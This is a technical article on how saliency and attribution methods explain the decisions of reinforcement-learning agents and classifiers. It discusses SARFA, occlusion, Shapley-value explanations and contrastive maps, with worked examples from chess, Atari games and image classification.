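- The fall in the advantage measures how much of its lead over the average action the first action loses. The lead is 1 at the start. Altering Y removes all of it, and altering Z removes two thirds, because a better third action raises the average. Altering X lowers the average by as much as the first action, so the lead stays at 1.
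- The rise in entropy measures how much more evenly softmax spreads the probability over the actions. Y and Z come out almost equal, although the agent would switch to the second action after one alteration and be torn between the first and third after the other.
- SARFA measures how much probability the first action loses, with a deduction for changes among the other actions.

Region X helps explain why the agent expects a good result, but not why it chose the first action, because the agent would still prefer that action by the same margin if X were altered.

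Entropy is not a reliable measure of whether the agent's choice changes, because it can fall when the agent switches to a different action. If altering a fourth region gave Q-values of 2, 5 and 0, the entropy would fall by 0.60, putting this region last in the entropy column, below X.

Part of the disagreement comes from using raw Q-values. Converting them to softmax probabilities before computing half the squared distance gives scores of 0 for X, 0.10 for Y and 0.09 for Z. This is the same order as SARFA's, even though the score still pools all the actions.

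Saulières sorts explanation methods for agents by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. All five scores in the table could be described as explaining a single action, so that category alone is not enough to interpret a method's map.

### How SARFA computes a score

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain one chosen action, â. They want the score to be specific, so that a region scores high if altering it lowers the expected reward of â much more than that of the other actions. They also want it to be relevant, so that a region scores low if altering it mainly changes the expected rewards of other actions.

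For specificity, SARFA compares the chosen action's softmax probability P in the original state s and the altered state s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

A change that affects all the Q-values equally cancels out, which is why region X scores 0.

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the remaining ones, before and after the alteration. It then measures how different the two sets of probabilities are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

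D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) · ln( P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a) ), with the sum running over all actions except â

D is 0 if the remaining actions keep the same probabilities relative to each other, and has no upper limit. The term K = 1/(1 + D) turns it into a number that is 1 when nothing has changed among these actions and approaches 0 as the change grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

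S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For region Z, the probability of the first action falls from 0.665 to 0.422, so Δp is 0.243. Among the other two actions, the probabilities swap from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.269 and 0.731, which gives D = 0.462, K = 0.684 and a score of 0.36. For region Y, the other two actions keep their values, so K is 1 and the score depends only on Δp, which is 0.358.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a region gets a high score only if both Δp and K are high. K therefore has little effect when Δp is small. With Δp at 0.05, lowering K from 1 to 0.25 reduces the score from 0.095 to 0.083. With Δp at 0.8, the same change in K reduces it from 0.89 to 0.38.

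### Where the formula departs from its aims

K only compares the remaining actions with each other, so it isn't affected by a change that raises all their Q-values equally. If altering a region changes the Q-values from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 2), K stays at 1 and the region scores 0.62. That is more than region Y, although the chosen action's Q-value hasn't changed. Lowering the chosen Q-value alone by 2 would give the same score, because softmax depends only on differences between Q-values. If an agent has just two actions, only one remains once the chosen one is excluded, so K is always 1 and the relevance term has no effect.

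The scores also depend on the unit of the Q-values. If altering another region lowers the first Q-value from 2 to 1.2, that region scores 0.32, slightly less than region Z. If every reward in the game were ten times as large, all the Q-values would be too, and this region would score 0.21 and Z only 0.15. The order of the two regions would change, although the agent's preferences would be the same. Scoring regions by the fall in the Q-value or in the advantage avoids this problem, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change their ranking.

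A negative Δp causes a different problem. Δp is negative when altering a region makes the agent more confident in its choice, for instance because the region contained something that favored another action. Puri and colleagues describe S as lying between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when Δp is negative. Suppose the Q-values are 3, 2.9 and 0, and an alteration changes the second one to −3. The first action's probability rises from 0.51 to 0.95, so Δp is about −0.44, while K is about 0.28. The numerator and denominator are both negative, and S is 1.49, higher than any region that supports the chosen action could score. If K were slightly larger than 0.44, S would be a large negative number.

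The paper gives no rule for regions where Δp is negative, so anyone implementing the formula has to add one. The simplest is to set the score of those regions to zero. The map then shows only the regions that support the chosen action and leaves out those that count against it.

An early version of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* prints K as the divergence D instead of 1/(1 + D). With that formula, region Y would score 0, because D is 0 when an alteration affects only the chosen action. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula would get maps that leave out the most specific regions.

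### A queen, a knight and a pawn

Puri and colleagues motivate SARFA with a chess position that contains a real counterpart to each of the three regions. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player, moves White's bishop to the square b6, where it traps Black's queen and one of Black's rooks. To alter the input, Puri and colleagues remove one piece at a time and use Stockfish to evaluate the moves again.

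White's queen on d1 takes no part in the trap. Removing it makes White's position much worse, so the values of all White's moves fall by about the same amount, as with region X. White's knight on a4 corresponds to region Y. It protects the bishop on b6, so without the knight Black could capture the bishop, and this move in particular would lose its value. Black's pawn on c6 corresponds to region Z, because removing it makes a different move, bishop to b4, more attractive.

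*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) scores each object in the image simply by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls when that object is removed. Occlusion Sensitivity uses the same output target but slides a patch across the image instead of removing whole objects. In the chess position, the object score marks the queen because the value of the bishop move falls when the queen is removed.

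Puri and colleagues present the queen and the pawn as two limitations of existing methods in general, but only a score that pools all the moves would be expected to mark the pawn. By their account, removing the pawn doesn't affect the value of the bishop's move to b6, so the score from Iyer and colleagues should be about zero for the pawn, as it is for region Z.

SARFA handles the queen well, because an equal change to all the moves cancels in the softmax. The pawn is harder, because, as Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, removing it lowers the relative value of the played move, but only by improving the other bishop move. Δp is therefore positive, and K has to lower the score.

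K can lower a piece's score only up to a point. Suppose 30 other moves are equally likely, and removing the pawn concentrates nearly all of their combined probability on one of them. Then D is about ln 30, or 3.4, and K is about 0.23. If Δp is also close to its maximum of 1, the pawn scores about 0.37. That is far less than the 1.0 it would get if K stayed at 1, but the pawn might still be visible on a map where few pieces score higher.

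The choice of action also changes the map. In another position, Puri and colleagues made SARFA maps for the three best moves. A pawn on g7 stood out in the map for a queen move that protects it, but not in the maps for the other two moves. All three maps used the same board and engine, so the difference comes from the move being explained.

All of these scores can miss important pieces because they come from removing one piece at a time. If two knights protected the bishop on b6, removing either would leave the other in place, so both might score close to zero even though the move depends on having at least one of them. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such dependencies between pieces. The scores also can't measure the importance of an empty square, since it has no piece to remove.

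### Explaining the position instead of the move

A map that marks White's queen would be correct if the question were why White stands well. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, takes the engine's evaluation of the whole position as the output target. Engines usually express it in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Spinnato converts an evaluation of s centipawns into a probability that White wins:

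p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · s))

An even position gives a probability of 0.5, and a lead worth one pawn gives about 0.59. Spinnato then removes many combinations of pieces, always keeping both kings, and uses SHAP, a method based on game theory, to calculate each piece's average effect. These effects and the 0.5 for a board with only the kings add up to the probability for the full position.

Two pieces of the same type can contribute very different amounts. In one position, a white rook with open lines contributed 0.56 in White's favor, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributed only 0.32 in Black's. In another, a white pawn counted in Black's favor because it blocked White's checkmates. These contributions make sense as descriptions of a position's value, but they don't explain why a player preferred one move to another. Spinnato makes the same distinction and describes SARFA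 as a method for explaining decisions.

Besides having different targets, the two methods measure a piece's contribution differently. Averaging over combinations would give some credit to both knights in the earlier example. But a piece's contribution then no longer equals the effect of removing that piece from the actual position, and many of the boards in the average could never arise in the game.

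### Do SARFA maps match what experts mark?

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles with one correct move each. Three experts with ratings above 2200, roughly the strength of a master, marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it.

SARFA agreed with the experts better than the scores from Greydanus and colleagues and from Iyer and colleagues did. The area under its ROC curve was 0.92, which means that SARFA scores a random important piece higher than a random unimportant one about 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Removing a random piece that the experts had not marked left the area at 0.92, as did removing a random piece that SARFA had not marked.

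Puri and colleagues used the same puzzles to test Δp alone, K alone, and other combinations of the two, including the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum. The harmonic mean agreed best with the experts, so the relevance term seems to add something to the softmax difference for chess. Testing the harmonic mean on new puzzles would have made this more convincing, since the best of several formulas on one set of puzzles may owe part of its lead to chance.

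### Do the maps help people solve puzzles?

In a second study, forty players with ratings from 1600 to 2000 tried to solve fifteen puzzles. They saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
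| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA maps. They did worse with either of the other two maps than with none, which suggests that a map can do harm when it explains something other than what the player wants to know. With the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, players answered faster than without a map but were wrong more often. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused players by marking several pieces unrelated to the solution.

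The numbers for Iyer and colleagues' method are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, these maps are marginally better than no map because they mark few pieces. In the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. Either the text or the table must be wrong, and the paper doesn't show which. The introduction also reports that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25 percent and reduces time by 31 percent over existing approaches, but neither figure matches any comparison in the table.

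The comparison between SARFA and no map doesn't depend on the disputed numbers. Forty players and fifteen puzzles make 600 answers, or about 150 for each condition if the split was even. The difference of 16 percentage points would then be nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But this calculation treats all the answers as independent, and each player gave up to fifteen of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

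The meaning of the improvement is less clear. The maps presumably explained the engine's own move, which is the solution in a puzzle with one correct move, so a good map serves as a hint. In one published example, Stockfish sacrifices its queen to force checkmate, and the SARFA map highlights the queen along with the rook and bishop that complete the attack. Highlighting only those three pieces makes the puzzle much easier for a player.

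That example also shows a gap in the formula. Removing the queen also removes its move, so the chosen action has no Q-value in the altered position. Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, which leaves Δp undefined for the piece that moves. Since the map marks the queen anyway, their program must handle this case separately, perhaps by setting the missing move's probability to zero.

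### Agreement with experts is not faithfulness

A map that matches the experts' choices agrees with human reasoning, but the match doesn't show that the map marks what the agent's output depends on. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* makes this objection. It also follows from how Puri and colleagues collected their data, since the experts explained why a move is good without examining how Stockfish arrived at it. *Chess Saliency Dataset (2020)*, their short description of the puzzles, describes the comparison as one with what experts pay attention to.

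Suppose a program plays the bishop to b6 only because it gives a bonus for bishops far up the board. It chooses the right move, but the knight on a4 has no influence on its choice. Experts would have marked the knight, so a map that wrongly marked it would score higher for agreement with them than a faithful map, which would leave it blank.

The opposite error is also possible. A simple rule, such as marking every piece that attacks or defends the square where the moving piece lands, might match the experts' choices quite well without using an engine. Puri and colleagues compared SARFA only with other saliency methods. Adding such a rule as a control would show how much of the 0.92 one can get from the position alone.

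Still, their result is better evidence for chess puzzles than it would be for most other tasks. Stockfish searches through the possible replies, so if removing the knight lets Black capture the bishop, the engine will find the capture and lower the value of the move. In a forced sequence of moves, the experts' reasons and the engine's calculations should largely match. An Atari agent computes its Q-values from pixels in a single pass, so its calculations need not match an expert's reasons. The version of Stockfish in these experiments has no neural network, and therefore no final layer to randomize, so the chess studies can't show whether SARFA maps depend on learned weights.

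Saliency maps did less well in a test that used the agent's own choices as the standard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's action from its maps. They made a map for every possible action and labeled each object, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, with the action whose map gave it the highest score. Their prediction was the most common label among the objects within a certain distance of the agent. They tested this on 7,419 frames from a simplified grid version of Pac-Man and 6,000 frames from each of three Atari games.

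Simple occlusion predicted the agent's actions better than SARFA and the gradient-based methods in most cases. Chen and colleagues applied softmax to the outputs before measuring the change, so their occlusion score is essentially Δp without the relevance term K. They also found that scores computed after softmax always did better than scores computed from the raw outputs. These results support the first half of SARFA's design, which compares the chosen action with its alternatives, but not the addition of K.

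The conflict with the chess ablation may come from the number of actions. The grid version of Pac-Man has four, so K compares only the other three, while a chess position often has dozens of moves. The voting scheme also compares scores between actions, whereas Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to rank the parts of an input for one chosen action. The insertion metric for Atari agents is closer to that purpose, and on it SARFA was best at identifying what affects the chosen action's advantage when the altered pixels were black.

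## Does a map of an action's value explain the action or the state?

A map of the chosen action's Q-value mostly explains how good the agent's situation is, and only partly why the agent chose that action. A Q-value is the state value plus the action's advantage. Wang and colleagues note that the chosen action's Q-value equals the state value if the agent always takes the best action. A map computed from one action's Q-value instead of all of them therefore excludes the other actions' values but still reflects the state value.

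One can split the score into two parts. Write m(I) for the mean Q-value over all actions, and A(I, a) for the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus that mean. Then

q(I, a) − q(I′, a) = [m(I) − m(I′)] + [A(I, a) − A(I′, a)]

The first bracket measures the change in the state's value, which is the mean here, and the second measures the change in the action's advantage, which is its lead over that mean. In the earlier example with three regions, altering region X lowers the action's value by 1, entirely through the mean. Altering region Y lowers it by 1.5, with 0.5 from the mean and 1 from the advantage. For region Z, the two changes cancel, so the score is zero even though the alteration makes another action as good as the chosen one.

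Wang and colleagues published an early illustration of the difference between explaining the state value and explaining the advantages. Their dueling network computes the two in separate streams, so they could make a gradient map of each. In the driving game Enduro, the value map marked the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road and marked a car only when it was immediately in front. Greydanus and colleagues could also map the actor and the critic separately, but in an ordinary deep Q-network one has to calculate the state value and the advantages from the network's outputs.

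### Testing maps against each part

Huber, Limmer and André built this separation into their insertion metric. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, they compute it as follows:

1. Replace every pixel of the frame, either with black or with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Restore the 84 pixels that score highest on the map, about 1.2 percent of the frame.
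3. Run the agent on the partly restored frame and record its output for the action that the map explains.
4. Restore the next 84 pixels and repeat until the whole frame is back.
5. Plot the recorded outputs as a curve and take the area under it.

If the map ranks the most important pixels first, the output should rise early, which makes the area large.

The output is measured either as the action's Q-value divided by its Q-value for the original frame, so that every curve ends at 1, or as the advantage, without any division. These measures were chosen because they varied least from state to state. Forcing every curve to run from 0 to 1 was much worse, since the agents sometimes gave the fully altered frame a higher value than the original, which turns the curve upside down. Because the two measures have different units, results can be compared between methods on the same measure, but not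 between measures.

With black filling, the average areas over 1,000 states per game were:

| Method | Pac-Man, Q-value | Pac-Man, advantage | Frostbite, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage | Space Invaders, Q-value | Space Invaders, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
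| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

In all three games, Occlusion Sensitivity beats SARFA on the Q-value but loses to it on the advantage. This is expected, because Occlusion Sensitivity measures the fall in the Q-value, while SARFA compares the action with its alternatives.

Breakout is an exception because LIME did best there on both the Q-value (7.48) and the advantage (0.71), using a different way of dividing the frame for each. As in the other games, Occlusion Sensitivity still beat SARFA on the Q-value, with 3.16 against 1.97, and SARFA did better on the advantage, with 0.53 against 0.02. In Space Invaders, all three versions of LIME also slightly beat Occlusion Sensitivity on the Q-value.

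The results vary a lot between states. Occlusion Sensitivity averages 3.08 in Pac-Man with a standard deviation of 3.2, and LIME averages 7.48 in Breakout with a standard deviation of 9.6. Averages over 1,000 states can still be fairly precise, but they are of little use for judging which method gives the better map of a particular frame.

### What a high area rewards

The area can be well above 1 even though each Q-value curve ends at 1. It appears to be the average height of the curve, so an area of 3.08 would mean that the agent's Q-value for the partly restored frames was, on average, about three times its Q-value for the real frame. This can happen if the map's order of restoration puts everything favorable first and everything unfavorable last. For instance, a Pac-Man frame that shows the pellets but not yet the ghosts may have a higher Q-value than the real frame.

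Occlusion Sensitivity produces that order because it keeps the sign of each change. Noise Sensitivity squares the changes, so a dangerous ghost can rank as high as a row of pellets. Restoring the ghost early then lowers the curve, even if the ghost has a large effect on the Q-value. Part of Noise Sensitivity's poor result may therefore come from losing the signs rather than from marking the wrong regions.

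Dividing by the original Q-value also gives more weight to states with low Q-values. The Pac-Man agent's Q-values range from around 1 to around 50, so a rise of 5 points adds 5 to the curve in a state at the bottom of that range and 0.1 in a state at the top. A few states with low values could account for much of an average like 3.08.

### The score in Pac-Man

The game score at the edge of the Pac-Man screen shows the difference between the two targets. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at for Pac-Man marked the score, while all the other methods frequently did. They explain that the score indicates the state's value well, but a player doesn't need it to choose the right move. If hiding the score lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, it acts like region X, and only a map of the state's value should mark it.

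This matches the Enduro maps, where the score appeared for the value stream. The agreement is useful because the two studies used different games, networks and types of map. But Huber and colleagues judged the Pac-Man maps by eye, and we can't tell from the rules of the game whether an agent uses the score to choose its moves. The blank spot on the SARFA maps is better evidence that the agent doesn't use the score this way. It isn't conclusive, because SARFA covers only a small circle at a time, and hiding one digit might have little effect when the others remain visible.

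### The fill color matters as much as the target

The first table uses black filling, as do the maps of Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA. To see how much this matters, Huber and colleagues made new maps with gray squares for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurred circles for SARFA. The results for Pac-Man changed greatly:

| Map | Reading | Black filling | Random filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
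| Occlusion Sensitivity, gray | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random maps | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA, black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random maps | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black filling, Occlusion Sensitivity was the best method on the Q-value when its squares were black, but it did worse than random maps when they were gray. With random filling, changing the squares from black to gray had the opposite effect.

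A black square on a mostly black screen deletes any object it covers and has no effect on empty areas. A gray square also adds a bright object to the screen, even where there was nothing before. Gray probably suits random filling because random values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is gray, and the network's early layers combine neighboring pixels. Blurring also did best with random filling and poorly with black, although it is supposed to avoid the choice of a color.

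The output target still matters when the alteration suits the filling. With random filling, gray Occlusion Sensitivity beat blurred SARFA on the Q-value in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders. On the advantage, blurred SARFA did better in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and the two did about equally well in Space Invaders. The two methods also used different alterations, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the result in the first table isn't specific to black filling.

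There may be no correct color for covering pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that altering pixels can produce images for which the network's learned function may not be well defined. The insertion metric has the same problem, since the game never shows a screen that is half noise. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows something narrower than which region mattered most. SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, while Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares shows which objects' presence mattered to the agent's evaluation of the state.

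### Tuning and judging by the same metric

Huber and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the insertion metric, so that metric can't serve as an independent check on the result. They picked the ten Pac-Man states for the tuning because the ranking of 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity on those states almost exactly matched the ranking on all 1,000. The lack of independence matters less for the other three games, because their states weren't used in the tuning.

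The methods also had unequal chances of getting good settings. There were ten candidates for Noise Sensitivity and 40 for Occlusion Sensitivity, while nearly all of the other 4,868 or so were for RISE and LIME. Although the tuning score averaged both fillings, tuning selected black for Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA, which then did badly with random filling. Tuning for random filling alone would have led to other settings and a different ranking.

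Better tuning wouldn't remove a more basic circularity. With the Q-value and black filling, the insertion metric nearly repeats Occlusion Sensitivity's own procedure in reverse, so the method should score well. A good score isn't quite guaranteed, because the map alters one region at a time while the metric restores many together. A good score therefore shows that the regions' separate effects roughly add up.

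The numbers are therefore good evidence that Q-values and advantages depend on different pixels, but weaker evidence that SARFA is the best way to explain a choice. Huber and colleagues could have tested this by adding a version of Occlusion Sensitivity that scores the fall in the advantage, A(I, a) − A(I′, a). If it beat SARFA when the metric uses advantages, SARFA's lead would come from targeting something similar to what the metric measures, not from its particular formula.

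### The advantage as an output target

Few methods use the advantage directly. The survey by Saulières, which covers work up to 2024, includes only one perturbation-based example, a method by Yan (2023) that blurs the frame.

The advantage can still mislead, because it compares the chosen action's value with the average over all actions, including ones the agent would never take. Suppose the Q-values are 2, 1.9 and −10. Altering one region raises the third value to 0, and the chosen action's advantage falls by 3.33, although that action still leads the second by 0.1. Altering another region lowers the first value to 1.8, which makes the agent switch to the second action, but the first action's advantage falls by only 0.13.

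A target that avoids this is the margin over the best alternative:

q(I, a) − max q(I, b), with the maximum taken over all actions b except a

The first alteration leaves this margin at 0.1, and the second changes it to −0.1. However, the margin ignores every alternative except the strongest. The difference between the Q-values of the chosen action and a particular bad move would better explain why the agent avoided that move.

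### Separating the explanations with Shapley values

Research on Shapley values gives a more formal account of the same ambiguity. A Shapley value divides the result of a cooperative game among its players. To find a player's share, one lets the players join in every possible order and averages how much the result changes when that player joins. With n players, and v(C) for the result that a group C achieves, player i gets

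φ(i) = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], with the sum running over all groups C without i

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) treat the parts of an agent's input, such as its coordinates on a grid, as the players in a Shapley value calculation. They give an example in which applying this method to a value function, as earlier studies had done, produces an explanation that has nothing to do with the agent's choice.

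The agent in the example moves on a small grid, where its position consists of a column x and a row y. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. Going north is best in all four squares, and is worth 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. Suppose the agent is in the lower left square:

- If neither coordinate is known, the expected Q-value of going north is 8.5.
- If only y is known, it is 8.
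- If only x is known, it is still 8.5.
- If both are known, it is 8.

Learning y lowers the Q-value by 0.5 whether or not x is already known, so y gets a Shapley value of −0.5 and x gets 0. The −0.5 correctly explains why the Q-value is below average, but it doesn't explain why the agent goes north, because the agent would go north whatever it knew about its position.

The state has less influence on the other targets in this example. If walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, the advantage of going north is 0.75 in the lower squares and 1 in the upper ones. Subtracting the mean removes most of the state's influence but not all of it, so y still gets −0.125. The margin over the best alternative is 1 everywhere, so y gets 0.

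### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain about an agent. Behavior is the probability that the agent takes a certain action. The outcome is the reward it can expect if it has to act in this state without some of its input. A prediction is an estimate of the expected reward that assumes the agent still sees all of its input. They analyze estimates of the state value and say that Q-values can be treated the same way, so a Q-value map explains a prediction.

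They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. Both turns at the first junction lead to the goal by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The direction and the distance each get the same Shapley value:

| Junction | Behavior | Outcome | Prediction |
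|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the reward. It does lower the predicted reward, because it shows that the goal is still far away. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random and average 4 points, while either part of the sign is enough to earn 9. The two parts share the difference of 5.

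An input can even help an agent while lowering the agent's predicted reward. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with two letters that are each A or B, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue gets a high positive value in explanations of the agent's behavior and of the outcome, since it narrows down the possible codes. Its value in an explanation of the prediction is strongly negative, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code instead of two. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so the predicted reward is zero in every state and no square gets any credit for the prediction. In an explanation of the outcome, the two squares the opponent has marked get the most credit, since they show where the agent must block.

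A deep Q-network chooses its action by comparing Q-values, so together they completely determine its behavior, although a single Q-value does not explain the choice on its own. The 2023 paper's claim that explanations of a value function "have no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent" is therefore too strong for this kind of network.

The same two papers also show how easy it is to give a plausible explanation for wrong numbers. In a taxi example, the 2023 paper accidentally swapped the contributions of x and y and still gave reasons for the swapped values. The 2025 paper corrects the mistake.

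### Hiding inputs and the cost of doing it

Shapley values separate the output targets clearly, but they leave the problem of how to alter the input. To hide an input, Beechey and colleagues average over the states the agent visits that match the inputs still visible. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a sign that points right at a distance of 2 miles. However, it can give credit to inputs that the agent doesn't use. In the road example, the distance gets 0.25 even if the car follows only the arrow, because the distance identifies the junction the car has reached. Drawing the hidden inputs independently of the visible ones would give such a car's distance no credit, but it would create signs that never occur, much as gray squares create screens that never occur.

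The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups doubles with each added input. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a Minesweeper board of 16 squares with about 175,000 states, which they describe as close to the feasible limit. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, so the number of possible groups has more than 2,000 digits.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the values instead. One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities when a placeholder value replaces some of the inputs. This network cannot distinguish states that differ only in the hidden inputs, so its best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities across those states. The network therefore learns what the placeholder means, unlike an agent that is shown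 a gray square for the first time. A second network learns to predict the Shapley values for any state and action, so they don't have to be calculated anew for each explanation.

Outcomes are harder to estimate than behavior or predictions because this requires finding out how much reward the agent would collect with part of its input hidden. Beechey and Şimşek avoid making a separate estimate for every combination of a state and a group of inputs by training a single value function, which takes the state to be explained and the visible inputs as additional information. None of the five perturbation methods in the Atari comparison measures outcomes in this sense, since they record the network's outputs for an altered frame and never let the agent play on from it.

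## Does the same choice matter in image classifiers and language models?

The choice of output to explain also matters in image classifiers and language models, but using all the outputs doesn't always make a map insensitive to the final layer. Noise Sensitivity adds up the squared changes in the outputs. A method that instead compares the outputs with each other can produce maps that are much more sensitive to the weights.

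### Labels that compete for pixels

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) built such a comparison into maps for image classifiers. They start with Gradient ⊙ Input, which scores each pixel for a label by multiplying the pixel's value by the gradient of the label's logit at that pixel. In a ReLU network without bias terms, these scores sum exactly to the logit, so each score can be treated as the pixel's contribution to it.

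They compute these scores for every label and then decide which pixels stay in the chosen label's map:

- A positive score stays only if it is higher than the pixel's score for every other label.
- A negative score stays only if it is lower than the pixel's score for every other label.
- All other scores become zero.

For example, a pixel that scores 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" stays in the map for "cat". If its score for "dog" were 4, it would disappear from that map, even though it would still raise the logit for "cat".

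With random weights, no label has an advantage over the others, so Gupta and Arora estimate that the probability of keeping a pixel is 1/k if there are k labels. But their rule keeps both the highest positive scores and the lowest negative ones, so the probability is closer to 2/k. (It is exactly (2/k)(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) for independent random scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative.) With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the rule keeps about 0.2 percent of the pixels, so the map is still nearly blank.

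Noise Sensitivity differs because its maps still largely follow the size of the change in the features when the final layer is random. When labels are compared at the same pixel, that size cancels because it scales every label's score equally. A pixel with a strong effect on the features is then no more likely to remain in the map than one with a weak effect.

The experiments support this reasoning. When Gupta and Arora randomized only the final layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, or any other single layer, the map of a bird became almost blank. Ordinary Gradient ⊙ Input maps still showed the bird each time. Adding the competition to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on VGG-16, a similar network, also removed much of the bird's outline.

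It is less clear why the maps of trained networks survive the competition between labels. One reason Gupta and Arora give is that the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as high as the others, so its scores must add up to more. Another is that each label's scores may be concentrated in a small part of the image. If that part is 20 percent, the scores of two labels overlap on only about 4 percent of the pixels. But this estimate covers only two labels. If the scores of 999 other labels were each concentrated in a random fifth of the image, the chosen label would have at least one competitor at practically every pixel.

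A nearly blank map can also pass the randomization test easily. For example, a method might draw the edges in a photograph if the classifier is confident and draw nothing otherwise. If a random final layer leaves the classifier unsure, the map changes from a full outline to a blank page, although the edges never explained anything. Gupta and Arora judged their maps by eye and didn't test whether removing the remaining pixels changes the output. Their results show that comparing outputs makes maps sensitive to the weights, but not that the output depends on the remaining pixels.

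### Logits and probabilities

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes every logit map if the amount depends on the input. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows this with a linear classifier. Raising the weight of pixel i by δ for every class raises all the logits by δ times the pixel's value, so the classifier makes the same predictions. But the pixel's score also rises by that amount in every class's map, and a large enough δ makes it the most important pixel in all of them.

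Perturbation-based maps of a single logit have the same problem as the map of one move's value that marked White's queen in the chess example.

Explaining the probability avoids this, but probabilities hardly change when the classifier is very confident, as in the earlier example with logits of 0, 0 and 10. In that example, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by 3 when the last logit drops to 7. Like the probability, they stay the same when the same amount is added to every logit.

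If a method alters one region at a time, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all rank the regions in the same order, because all three rise and fall together. The choice among them affects how visible the smaller effects are, but using the logit instead can change the order.

The scale matters more when one combines scores from several predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) discusses this for methods that trace a language model's predictions to its training documents. The usual loss is −ln p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. This factor approaches zero as the model becomes confident, so words it predicts confidently contribute almost nothing to a document's score. The gradient of the log-odds does not contain this factor.

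### Contrasts between classes

Wang and Wang turn an ordinary map into a contrastive one by subtracting the maps of the other classes. If φ(t) is the map for class t, the new map is

φ(t) − Σ α(s) φ(s), with α(s) = exp(z(s)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Both sums leave out class t. The weights α are the softmax probabilities of the remaining classes, so those with the highest scores get the most weight. For gradient maps, the result is exactly the gradient of the log-odds. The gradient of the probability is the same map multiplied by p(t)(1 − p(t)), so explaining the probability instead of the logit gives the contrastive map.

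In one bird photograph, a classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. The ordinary GradCAM maps for the two species both highlighted the bird. Blurring the pixels that the ordinary map marked as counting against "albatross" lowered its probability to below 0.05, when it should have raised it. With the contrastive map, the same procedure raised the probability to 0.835.

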